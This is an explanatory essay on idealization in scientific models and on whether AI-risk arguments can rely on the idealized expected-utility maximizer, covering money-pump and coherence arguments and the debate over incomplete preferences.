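# Idealization in scientific models and the idealized agents of AI-risk arguments

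## What idealization is and the three kinds Weisberg distinguishes

In the philosophy of science, idealization is the deliberate introduction of a false or distorting assumption into a model. Physicists assume frictionless planes, biologists assume infinitely large populations, and economists assume people who never make mistakes in reasoning. The people who use these models don't believe the assumptions, so philosophers have asked what purpose they serve and when conclusions that depend on them still hold for the real world. These questions now matter in practice because several well-known arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence concern an idealized agent, which no physical machine could exactly match, that always chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.

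A *model* is a simpler thing that scientists study in place of a more complicated one. It can be a wooden ship in a tank of water, a set of equations or an imaginary population. The part of the world that the model stands for is its *target system*. Two stock examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* are Bohr's model of the atom, whose targets are real atoms, and the Lotka–Volterra equations, whose targets are real predators and prey. In Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, the philosopher Michael Weisberg describes modelling as surrogate reasoning, in which one tries to understand the simple thing and then its relation to the complicated one. That relation can be complicated even when the model is a careful replica. An engineer who measures the water resistance of a 1:100 model ship cannot multiply the result by a hundred to get the real ship's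 resistance, because the relation between the two is nonlinear.

### Leaving out, distorting, approximating

A model can leave something out without being false. An astronomer who gives only the position of each planet over time has described a few of its properties truly. This is *abstraction*. Treating the planets as perfect spheres is *idealization*, since no planet has that shape. Many models contain both, and a modeller can easily move from one to the other without noticing, because leaving the friction term out of an equation amounts to asserting that friction is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers use "abstraction" more broadly, to include neglecting a cause that makes a difference, which is a distortion under the stricter usage.

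Approximation is different again. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, proposed to draw the line by asking whether the scientist has brought in a second system. An approximation is an inexact description of the target system itself. An idealization, in Norton's sense, is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target. He illustrates this with a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a weakly resisting medium. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k a friction coefficient, its speed v obeys

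dv/dt = g − kv

and the solution is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When k is small and little time has passed, the first term, gt, is close to the exact speed. If g is 9.8 metres per second squared and k is 0.01 per second, the exact speed after one second is 9.75 metres per second and gt is 9.80. After a hundred seconds the figures are about 619 and 980, so gt is a good estimate only early in the fall. Using v = gt to describe the real body is an approximation, whereas imagining a second body that falls in a vacuum, for which v = gt is exactly true, and reasoning about that body is an idealization.

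Norton distinguishes approximation from idealization because the step from the first to the second can fail. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched along one axis into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36. The infinitely long body is a cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The cylinder therefore gives the wrong ratio for long ellipsoids, however long they are. Sometimes there is no suitable limiting system. The exponential law of growth fits a colony of bacteria better the more bacteria there are, but for an infinite colony it reduces to the empty statement that infinity equals infinity.

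Norton uses "idealization" for the substitute system, while most writers use it for the act of distorting. The two usages are roughly compatible, because making the false assumption puts the substitute in the target's place.

### McMullin on Galileo

Ernan McMullin's *Galilean Idealization* (1985) traced the modern technique to Galileo and, as Ladyman explains in *Idealization*, divided it by what the scientist simplifies. In *construct idealization* the scientist simplifies the model, the conceptual representation of the object. Galileo treated a small part of the earth's surface as flat, and he treated weights on a beam as hanging at exact right angles to it, although their lines converge towards the centre of the earth. In *causal idealization* the scientist simplifies the situation by separating causes that act together in nature, either with apparatus or in thought. Galileo compared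 falling bodies in denser and thinner media and treated the void as the limiting case, in which all of them would fall at the same speed. He also reasoned, without running the experiment, about where a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship would land.

McMullin further divided construct idealization into formal and material kinds. A *formal* idealization simplifies a factor that the scientist knows to be relevant. For example, one can calculate the orbits of the planets as if the sun were at rest, though its motion affects them. A *material* idealization leaves something unspecified because it does not matter for the purpose at hand. The kinetic theory of gases, for instance, does not specify what is inside molecules. McMullin was interested in how scientists later add detail back to both kinds. His example is Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom, which began as an electron on a circular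 orbit around a proton at rest. Physicists then let the nucleus move slightly around the common centre of gravity, made the orbit elliptical, and later added the effects of relativity.

McMullin took the success of such corrections as evidence for scientific realism, the view that successful science describes, at least roughly, what the world is like, including the parts nobody can observe. Saatsi (2015), in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*, quotes the central passage. If Bohr's first model had merely reproduced the observations and bore no resemblance to the structure of the atom, there would be no reason to expect that undoing one of its simplifications would lead to a new prediction that experiments confirm. Since this works rather consistently, McMullin saw in it "a strong argument for a moderate version of scientific realism". The argument requires that the corrections not be ad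 hoc, a condition Bakshi (2022) includes in his summary of McMullin in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*. With enough adjustable terms, one can make almost any false model fit the data, and that kind of success would not be evidence about structure.

Two years before McMullin's paper, Cartwright (1983), in *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, drew a much more troubling conclusion from the same practices. She objected to the fundamental laws, which physicists reach by subtracting interfering causes altogether. As Ladyman reports her reasoning, such laws hold only if all other things are equal, but other things never are equal, and the list of ways they might fail to be is potentially infinite. In her view, physicists therefore gain generality by giving up truth, because "the fundamental laws are true only of the objects in the model". She did not object to the frictionless plane, since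 one can put a friction coefficient back, and the law is then approximately true of very smooth surfaces in a laboratory.

Ladyman answers that the messy, down-to-earth laws she trusts also describe abstract pictures of concrete things. The textbook law of the simple pendulum, for example, holds only for swings of less than about ten degrees, where the sine of the angle nearly equals the angle. This seems right, and it makes her distinction between laws and models hard to maintain. But McMullin's argument still applies only to models that scientists have corrected using theory, and it supports the parts of those models that survived. Saatsi adds that some idealizations are not Galilean, because nobody knows how to remove them. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers' standard account of removing idealizations has itself become too idealized.

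### Weisberg's taxonomy

Philosophers had produced several conflicting accounts of idealization by 2007, and Weisberg saw little sign that they were converging. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), he proposed that these accounts described different activities. All of the activities involve intentionally introducing distortion, but they differ in what the scientist ultimately wants from the model and in what justifies the distortion in the meantime. The details below follow Rohwer and Rice (2013), who quote Weisberg's definitions in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* before disagreeing with him.

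*Galilean idealization*, the kind McMullin had studied, introduces distortions to make a problem tractable. The justification is practical, because nobody can solve the undistorted problem with present mathematics and computing power. The goal is still a complete and accurate representation of the target, so the distortion is temporary and is no longer justified once the undistorted problem can be solved. Galileo, for example, wanted to know how bodies accelerate in a medium without resistance. He had no such medium, so he studied the least resistant one available and assumed that it behaved in approximately the same way. Experimenters who can produce a vacuum no longer need that assumption.

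In *minimalist idealization*, a scientist seeking an explanation includes in the model only the core causal factors, which Weisberg defines as those that "make a difference to the occurrence and essential character of the phenomenon". His example, which he shares with the philosopher Michael Strevens, is the explanation of Boyle's law, which states that the pressure of a gas at constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. The explanation assumes that gas molecules never collide with one another. They do collide, but in a gas at low pressure the collisions make no difference to the prediction. Strevens argues that the false assumption is useful because it marks the collisions as irrelevant. Minimalist distortions are therefore permanent, and a better computer would give scientists no reason to remove them.

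In *multiple-models idealization*, the scientist stops looking for a single best model. Weisberg justifies this with an argument from the biologist Richard Levins that the qualities scientists want in a model trade off against one another. Greater precision, for instance, reduces generality. A scientist who wants several of these qualities may therefore need several models, whose assumptions contradict each other. The US National Weather Service forecasts with three such models because it has found that this gives the most accurate predictions, and no one expects them to merge into one true model. The distortion in the models can remain as long as the trade-offs do.

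A reader therefore cannot identify the kind of idealization from the false sentence alone. "There is no friction" may be a Galilean idealization when an engineer assumes it because no better calculation is available, and a minimalist one when a physicist is explaining something that friction does not affect. To classify it, the reader has to know what the modeller was trying to do and why the falsehood seemed acceptable.

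Rohwer and Rice accept the three kinds but deny that they cover every idealization. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Animals of the same species that compete for food or mates often hold back instead of fighting to the death. Biologists at the time commonly explained this restraint by the good of the group. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know whether selection among individuals could also produce it. In the game, two animals meet over a resource worth V in reproductive success. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which lowers its reproductive success by C. A Dove makes a display and retreats if the other attacks. Two Hawks get (V − C)/2 each on average, a Hawk that meets a Dove gets V while the Dove gets nothing, and two Doves get V/2 each.

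If the harm from injury (C) exceeds the value of the resource (V), neither strategy can take over. A lone Hawk does better than the Doves around it, and a lone Dove does better than the Hawks around it, because they keep injuring one another. The mixture is stable when both strategies have the same average payoff, which happens when the share of Hawks is V/C. With V = 2 and C = 10, a fifth of the animals are Hawks, and Hawks and Doves both average 0.8. We can therefore explain why restraint persists without appealing to the good of the group.

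To get this result, the model must assume an infinite population, asexual reproduction, random pairing, payoffs that never change and a perfect link between winning the resource and reproducing, among other falsehoods. Rohwer and Rice find that this idealization fits none of Weisberg's three kinds, and they call it *hypothetical pattern idealization*. It is not multiple-models idealization, because one model is enough for the purpose. It is not Galilean, because the assumptions let the result apply to very different species, so more computing power would give no reason to remove them. They argue that it is not minimalist either, because the modellers were asking whether individual selection *could* produce restraint, and did not try to represent the actual causes of restraint in any population. Rohwer and Rice say that such a model can be explanatory, because it helps us understand why animals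 hold back, without being an explanation of any actual case.

A defender of Weisberg might reply that the game does isolate a real cause, the contribution of natural selection in general, and so is minimalist after all. Rohwer and Rice answer that no real population undergoes a selection process of the type in the model. How convincing this is depends on how narrowly one defines a type of process. If "fighting pays less the more fighters there are" counts as a type, many real populations may undergo it, and the defender's reply stands. Their other point is harder to answer: a modeller can aim to show that something is possible without any interest in showing what happened. *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg 2014), a literature review published a year after Rohwer and Rice's paper, nevertheless kept the original three kinds.

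### The idealized agent

Fully rational agents stand beside frictionless planes and point masses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of familiar idealizations. The version that matters for arguments about AI is the *expected-utility maximizer*. Such an agent has a set of options. It assigns every possible outcome o a number u(o), the utility of that outcome, which is higher the more the agent wants it. It also has a probability p(o | a) for each outcome, given that it chooses option a. The expected utility of the option is the sum over all outcomes

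EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

and the agent always picks an option for which this sum is highest.

Suppose the agent has $100 and can stake it on a bet that leaves it with $400 with probability 0.4 and with nothing otherwise. Suppose also that its utility is the square root of the dollars it ends up with, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If it keeps the money, its utility is √100 = 10. If it bets, its expected utility is 0.4 × √400 + 0.6 × √0 = 8. It keeps the money, although the bet would leave it with $160 on average. A second agent, whose utility is simply the number of dollars, compares 160 with 100 and bets. Both are expected-utility maximizers. The formula fixes how wants and probabilities combine into a choice and leaves open what the agent wants. (Decision theorists derive it from a few axioms about preferences; whether a capable AI must obey those axioms is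 a separate dispute.)

This description is false of any real agent in at least three ways. First, the maximizer has unlimited computation. It need not know everything, since it works with probabilities, but it must go through every option and every outcome without using any time or effort, whereas real agents look at a few plans and stop. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible plans. At a billion plans a second, it would need about 3,000 years to look at each of them once, even without weighing any uncertainty about where they lead.

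The maximizer's preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often seem to be in neither state. Someone who cannot decide between a career in law and one in music will usually still be undecided if the law firm adds a hundred dollars to its offer. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have made them choose law. A single utility function cannot represent this kind of indecision, because it assigns each outcome a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

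The maximizer also has a single utility function, which stays the same from one choice to the next and however someone describes the options. A person's wants can change without any error in calculation. Someone who at twenty would have given up almost anything to become a pianist may have little interest in it at forty. The model leaves out such changes because it has only one set of wants.

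## When a deliberately false assumption can be trusted

Astronomers can predict eclipses while treating planets as perfect spheres, so the fact that no real agent is an expected-utility maximizer does not by itself discredit a model that assumes one. Before believing a conclusion drawn from a false assumption, we need to know how much the conclusion depends on the falsehood. The most familiar way to find out is *de-idealization*, which means relaxing the assumption, or comparing the model with something more realistic, and seeing what changes.

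### Correcting a pendulum

Physicists can solve the pendulum both with and without its best-known idealization. A weight on a string of length L, at an angle θ from the vertical (in radians), accelerates back according to

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

This equation is awkward to solve. For small angles, however, sin θ is nearly equal to θ, and with θ in its place the equation becomes easy. The period, which is the time for one full swing back and forth, is then

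T₀ = 2π√(L/g)

For a 1-metre pendulum this is about 2.01 seconds, however wide the swing. A real pendulum takes longer, because sin θ is always smaller than θ and gravity therefore pulls the weight back less strongly than the simplified equation implies. Nave, in *Large Amplitude Pendulum*, explains that the full equation leads to an elliptic integral, which one can approximate by a series. A worked exercise, *Percent Error at 30 Degrees*, gives the first terms for a pendulum that starts from rest at angle θ₀:

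T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072)

At an amplitude of 20 degrees, the corrections add about 0.8% to the period, nearly all of it from the θ₀² term. At 90 degrees, that term adds 15.4% and the next one 2.2%, while the exact period is 2.37 seconds, 18% longer than the ideal. In *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, Lima and Arun (2006) derived a simpler expression for wide swings and found that it agreed well with experimental data.

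We therefore know how much error the small-angle assumption causes. Someone who can tolerate an error of 1% can use the simple formula for swings of up to about 23 degrees to each side. A clockmaker needs far more accuracy, because a clock designed for the ideal period but swinging 20 degrees to each side would lose about eleven minutes a day. The exact formula still assumes a point-sized weight on a massless string in a vacuum, so this check corrects only one of the false assumptions.

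### Approaching the ideal

The philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed a general condition for applying conclusions about an ideal system to a real one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, if we imagine refining the real situation step by step towards the ideal, the system's behaviour must also get closer to the ideal behaviour. The pendulum meets this condition, since the error in its idealized period falls from 18% at 90 degrees to 1.7% at 30 degrees and 0.2% at 10 degrees. Someone who could not solve the full equation could still see the trend by timing a few swings.

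One good match would not be enough, because errors can cancel, as Laymon (1989) warned. Suppose a student believes that g is 9.66 metres per second squared instead of 9.81, and applies the simple formula to a 20-degree swing. The two errors cancel, and the student gets the correct answer of 2.02 seconds. At 90 degrees the student still gets 2.02, but the pendulum takes 2.37. Laymon thought engineers in particular needed to ask how far a close fit in tested cases would extend to new ones. Wheeler, in *Idealization, scientific realism, and the improvement model of confirmation*, goes further and considers it deeply flawed to infer from successful corrections that a theory is sound, as realists like McMullin do.

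Laymon's condition can also fail outright. At a *singular limit*, a system approaches the ideal but its behaviour does not, as with the lengthening ellipsoids whose ratio of surface to volume never approaches the cylinder's. The most debated example concerns phase transitions such as boiling. In statistical mechanics, a perfectly sharp transition occurs only in a system with infinitely many particles, but the water in a real kettle has finitely many. Robert Batterman takes such limits as a sign of emergent phenomena, whereas Jeremy Butterfield considers them compatible with explaining the whole by its parts.

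The curve y = tanh(Nx) illustrates the difficulty. It rises smoothly from −1 to 1 for every finite N and jumps only in the limit of infinite N. With N = 10,000, it is already within a hundred-millionth of 1 when x is 0.001, and no ordinary measurement could distinguish it from a jump. The infinite model therefore correctly predicts what an instrument will read, even though it wrongly implies that the finite curve has a break. The corresponding worry for idealized agents is that an almost perfectly rational agent might not behave almost like a perfectly rational one, so someone has to show that it does.

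### What the assumption is used to claim

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman defended unrealistic assumptions by claiming that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Musgrave (1981) replied in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory* that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. A *negligibility assumption* states that some factor has too little effect to matter. A *domain assumption* states where the theory applies. A *heuristic assumption* only makes the theory easier to develop. A physicist who says that a pendulum's swing is small might mean that the width of the swing hardly affects the period (negligibility), that the formula applies only to narrow swings (domain), or that the class will start with narrow swings and cover wide ones later (heuristic).

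Mäki's *The truth of false idealizations in modeling* discusses the assumption that an economy is closed, meaning that it has no imports or exports. This is false of almost every country, but an economist could use it and claim only that foreign trade affects inflation too little to matter for a central bank's rough forecast. That claim may be true, and is more likely to be true of the United States than of Finland, which depends more on trade. The economist could also claim that the model applies only where trade is negligible. Both claims are partly about real economies, so evidence can support them. A promise to relax the assumption later is about what economists will do, and Mäki finds that it does little to justify using the assumption now.

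Musgrave also conjectured that, under criticism, a negligibility assumption becomes a domain assumption and then a heuristic one, without anyone noticing. This could happen in arguments about AI. Someone says that an advanced AI will be approximately an expected-utility maximizer. When a critic points to inconsistent choices, they reply that the argument covers only AIs that do maximize expected utility, and later that maximization is a useful starting point. Each retreat may be reasonable, but it also requires a weaker conclusion about real AI systems.

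Friedman compared the assumption that firms maximize profit to the assumption of a vacuum in Galileo's law of falling bodies. Assuming a vacuum does little harm when calculating the fall of a cannonball, but it ruins the calculation for a feather. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, objects that profit maximization corresponds to gravity, not to the vacuum. Physicists assume a vacuum to isolate gravity, and economists assume that other motives are absent to isolate profit maximization. I think this objection also applies to AI-risk arguments, because maximization is the supposed cause of the dangerous behaviour, so its absence from a real system could not be ignored the way slight air resistance can.

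### Models that resist correction

Several philosophers think that requiring de-idealization is too strict. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, describes a model in which a fluid consists of point particles on a hexagonal grid. The particles move one step at a time in one of six directions and turn by 60 degrees when they collide. No fluid is like this, yet the model reproduces many large-scale patterns of real flow. The false assumptions can't be corrected separately, because the model doesn't exist without the grid. Batterman and Rice justify such models by *universality*, the fact that physically different systems can behave alike on a large scale because most of their details don't affect that behavior. Critics doubt that a model can explain a fluid's behavior this way unless the two share at least some features.

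Rice's biological example is a model of a maximizer. Eiders, which are sea ducks, dive for mussels in the Arctic winter, and they often dive most when strong currents make diving least rewarding. Biologists divided a 372-minute tidal cycle into one-minute steps. At each step, the model duck could dive, rest on the water or haul out onto the ice. They calculated the plan that gained the most energy, allowing for the time a duck needs to digest. This plan matched the observed pattern better than models based only on the available time or the net energy gained from each dive.

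To link the best plan to evolution, however, such models need false assumptions much like those of the Hawk-Dove game. Rice argues that these assumptions distort natural selection, the process that is supposed to explain the behaviour, so the biologists can't defend them as distortions of irrelevant factors. This seems right, but the biologists did compare the predicted dives with those of real ducks, and without that comparison there would be much less reason to take the model seriously.

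Knuuttila and Morgan's *Deidealization* (2019) argues that de-idealization is not simply idealization in reverse. Scientists seldom start with a full description and remove things from it. They often start with something simple, whose parts may depend on one another so closely that changing one makes the others unworkable. One example is the economist Frank Knight's "economic man" of 1921, who has perfect knowledge and foresight. Knight later described him as a slot machine, with no intelligence or power of reasoning. Adding some ignorance would therefore not be enough to make him realistic. He would also need intelligence and the power to reason, and Knuuttila and Morgan observe that supplying these is a considerable problem in artificial intelligence.

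In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik places the burden of proof on philosophers who want to set aside what idealizations contribute to explanation. She had earlier argued that scientists make little effort to remove idealizations or control their influence, because greater accuracy is often not their goal.

In their reply, Luo and Chua concede that nobody can compare a model with a complete representation of the world, since nobody has one. If justification required such a comparison, Bohr's model of the atom would have been unjustified in the 1920s because physicists did not know what was inside a proton. But scientists can compare a model with something less false, and they describe three weaker procedures for doing so.

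In *intra-model de-idealization*, the scientist varies a quantity within one family of models, as with the angle of the pendulum. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, ignores the volume of the molecules and the forces between them. The van der Waals equation includes both:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here *a* represents the attraction between molecules and *b* their volume. As both approach zero, the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. It also shows that the ideal gas law works best at low pressure and high temperature.

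*Inter-model de-idealization* is used when no such quantity is available. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that the singularity inside, where the theory breaks down, was a product of that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later derived singularities without assuming this symmetry, using quite different mathematics. Their theorems assumed the existence of certain surfaces from which light cannot escape outwards, and later work showed that these can form under general conditions. A model can also be compared with one from another field, as when physicists argue that gravitational waves carry energy because they resemble electromagnetic waves in the relevant respects.

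*Measurement de-idealization* compares successive versions of a model with a growing body of measurements. Bohr's model predicted the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, to within three figures of the measured value. Arnold Sommerfeld's relativistic version then accounted for the splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines into closely spaced ones, known as fine structure. These comparisons showed physicists which corrections reduced the remaining error and gave them reason to use the model. They abandoned it when other discrepancies persisted through many corrections, even before Erwin Schrödinger produced a replacement.

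Luo and Chua acknowledge that some readers will find their account too permissive, and one of their examples shows why. In the 1960s, physicists used the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets, to predict a number that describes how gases behave near the critical point, where liquid and gas become indistinguishable. Older models gave 3, the Ising model gave about 5.2, and experiments suggested 4.2, so the Ising model was only slightly closer. Most of its support came from later refinements and experiments that improved the agreement. For idealized agents, this is probably the most useful of the three procedures, because it requires only predictions and something to measure.

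### Idealized agents as a research method

Some AI researchers defend idealized agents on other grounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, recommends *unbounded analysis*, which means working out how a program would behave with more computing power than any physical machine could have. He argues that someone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power doesn't yet understand it. His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because a position does not determine the next move in the way that a sum determines its answer. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. No computer could run it, and IBM's Deep Blue needed several further ideas to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later.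 But Shannon understood what a chess program had to do, which Poe had not.

The method has known hazards. Nobody can run the program, so mistakes take longer to find, and the researcher may assume away the part of the problem that was confusing. For example, suppose we want to know how an AI could safely design its own successor. The problem looks easy if we let the AI simulate the successor exactly, but then the AI must be larger than the successor, which rules out the case in which it builds something more capable than itself.

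Chess is also a favourable example because programs that search further ahead generally play better, which anyone can check by playing them. Whether AI systems come to resemble expected-utility maximizers as they improve is a separate empirical question, and researchers have begun to study it by measuring AI preferences.

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defended a similar approach against the demand for experiments. Agent foundations is the attempt to work out mathematically what agents are and how powerful ones would behave. Altair wrote that he could not experiment on powerful agents because they did not exist, that creating one would be too dangerous, and that existing AI models did not show the phenomenon he was studying. He compared his work to Alan Turing's theory of computation, which did not depend on experiments with computers.

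Commenters on the post disagreed sharply. One pointed out that humans and current AI models can both be tested, and asked why a theory that applied to neither should apply to the first dangerous AI. The same critic thought the comparison with Turing reflected a selection effect, since people remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Another commenter answered that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that thought experiments gave physics some of its central concepts. A third compared the field to string theory and complained of its "persistent failure" to connect idealized models to real systems. In one tentative counterexample, a commenter had used an idealized theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis, to forecast how well language models would do on a certain prediction task. He reported that the forecast had apparently come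 true, but called the connection very loose.

Altair replied that he wanted a theory that made testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years he did not have one, so there was nothing to check yet. That is a fair answer from someone working on a hard problem, though his claim that existing systems are irrelevant gets weaker as AI agents become more capable. Without testable predictions, his work also can't yet support anyone's prediction about what a real AI will do.

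## Whether avoiding exploitation makes an AI an expected-utility maximizer

Some writers do make a prediction about real AI systems. They expect sufficiently capable ones to behave like expected-utility maximizers, because an agent that chooses in any other way is open to exploitation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), where exploitation means losing resources with no compensating benefit by the system's own values. Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In premises, the argument runs:

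1. An agent that does not act as if it were maximizing expected utility will accept some series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not accept such a series of trades.
3. So a sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it were maximizing expected utility.

The conclusion is only about behaviour, so the AI need not store a table of utilities or multiply anything by a probability. Yudkowsky also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve, but adds that humans may be unable to spot a powerful machine's remaining inconsistencies, in which case it would look coherent to them.

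### The four axioms

The usual route to expected utility starts with an agent's preferences over gambles, where a sure thing counts as a gamble with one possible outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
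- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers a gamble that yields A with some probability, and C otherwise, to the same gamble with B in place of A.

They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Decision theorists call this kind of result a *representation theorem*.

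The proof constructs the utilities from the preferences. If the best outcome is a car, the worst is getting nothing, and a bicycle is in between, the proof gives the car a utility of 1 and getting nothing a utility of 0. Given the other axioms, continuity guarantees that the agent finds some chance of the car exactly as good as the bicycle. If that chance is 30%, the bicycle has a utility of 0.3. Independence lets us replace the bicycle in any gamble with a 30% chance of the car, so a 50% chance of the bicycle is worth a 15% chance of the car. Every gamble reduces in this way to some chance of the car, which is its expected utility, and the agent prefers the gamble with the larger chance.

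The theorem is not about trades or losses, so anyone who uses it in the argument about AI must show separately that an agent violating an axiom exposes itself to a sure loss. The standard way to show this is with a money pump.

### A money pump in pennies

Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose they will pay a penny to swap a slice for one they prefer, and they start with a slice of mushroom pizza and a dollar. They pay a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, a second to swap pineapple for onion, and a third to swap onion for mushroom. They now have the slice they started with and 97 cents. After 33 rounds, they have the same slice and one cent.

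Someone with a consistent ranking would stop trading once they had their favourite topping. The argument gives the customer a reason to have some ranking, but it does not favour any of the six possible strict rankings of three toppings over the others.

### Continuity, and the price of immunity

The philosopher Adam Bales rejects both premises of the argument. He finds no money pump that exploits violations of continuity. An AI that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad would pay a penny to remove a 1% chance of that outcome, and would pay the same to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance. This violates continuity, because the AI won't accept any risk of the outcome, however small, to save a penny. The AI may be extravagant, but it hasn't suffered a sure loss, since each penny buys something it wants. Bales suggests that we could use formal models without continuity,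 or keep the axiom because it makes the model simpler. If we keep it for simplicity, it is one more idealization, with no support from money pumps.

Bales also doubts that advanced AI will avoid all exploitation. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards still decide by majority vote, even though voting can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, by two votes to one each time.

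Immunity to money pumps may be less useful than it seems. To run a money pump, an exploiter must know the victim's preferences and have the right goods to offer. Perfectly consistent preferences also don't protect an agent from fraud, threats or an exploiter's superior knowledge. Pursuing immunity has drawbacks too. Developers could use the same effort to make the AI better at something else, and choosing exactly as a maximizer would is computationally intractable when the agent's picture of the world is detailed. Bales concludes that the drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits. His case is weaker for an AI that strangers can probe at will, and he notes that an adversary with access to an AI's source code might find some kinds of exploitation easier.

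### Why any behaviour maximizes something

Even if the argument succeeded, its conclusion might tell us nothing about what an AI will do. For any agent, we can define a utility function over complete histories of the world:

u(h) = 1 if the agent acts throughout h exactly as it in fact would, and 0 otherwise

Whatever the agent does maximizes this function. The AI researcher Rohin Shah made this objection in 2018. Under this definition, even a robot that only twitches on the floor is maximizing expected utility.

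The pizza customer can use the same defence. Perhaps they wanted pineapple at noon, onion at one minute past and mushroom a minute later, and thought three pennies a fair price. We can call the three pennies a loss only if we assume the customer cares about pizza and money and not about the order of events. The argument about AI needs a similar assumption about what the AI wants. Bales suggests supporting it with evidence from current training methods, or by arguing that successful agents will tend to have simple goals. But then much of what we can predict will come from what we know about the AI's goals, and rather little from the theorem.

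In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replied that the objection treats a question about probability as one about logic. She also argued that an agent is not coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour, since coherence depends on the preferences that actually produce the behaviour. Her example is a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they had at $5. One could invent a utility function that this sequence maximizes. But if the assistant actually prefers its user to have more money and better access to the gym, both the assistant and the people who built it have a reason to change it.

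### Incomplete preferences

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, challenged the argument on the completeness axiom. He reviewed the theorems usually cited and found none that links a failure to maximize expected utility with a *dominated strategy*, one that leaves the agent worse off than another available strategy in some respect it cares about and better off in none. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness matters for the other axioms too, because the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for them also assume it.

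The person who cannot decide between law and music, even with an extra hundred dollars from the law firm, has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. If they hold the law offer with the extra money, they may trade it for the place in music, since they prefer neither. For the same reason, they may then trade the place in music for the law offer without the extra money, which leaves them with the offer they started with, less a hundred dollars.

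But their preferences never forced them to do this. Thornley proposes a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, a person who has turned down law with the hundred dollars will not later accept law without it, so they keep the place in music. The rule never requires them to act against a preference, because they do not prefer law without the bonus to music. They avoid the loss even though no single utility function represents their preferences.

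A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* found completeness a reasonable assumption and challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent, economically useful system without complete preferences. This is a fair question about which systems people will build, but the original argument was that an AI *must* come to resemble an expected-utility maximizer to avoid exploitation. To refute that, Thornley needs only to show that an agent could avoid exploitation without resembling one.

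John Wentworth and David Lorell maintained that agents with preferential gaps do play dominated strategies. Petersen (2023) proved in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that they need not, even under uncertainty. Under his rule, which resembles Thornley's, the agent considers the plans it still finds acceptable and picks any that did not previously lose to another of them. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design an AI that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button.

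Another worry is that the rule might gradually fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences. The person who has given up the better law offer now refuses the worse one, just as someone who preferred music would. Petersen answers that the agent chose a whole plan at the start, when other plans were equally permissible. He likens the agent to a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was arbitrary. He also proved a limit on how far the gaps can close for some agents that do not know which choices lie ahead. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the agent still fills in the gaps, only at the first moment. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour. Once such an agent has a plan, it may look like a maximizer, but we could not have predicted the plan from its preferences.

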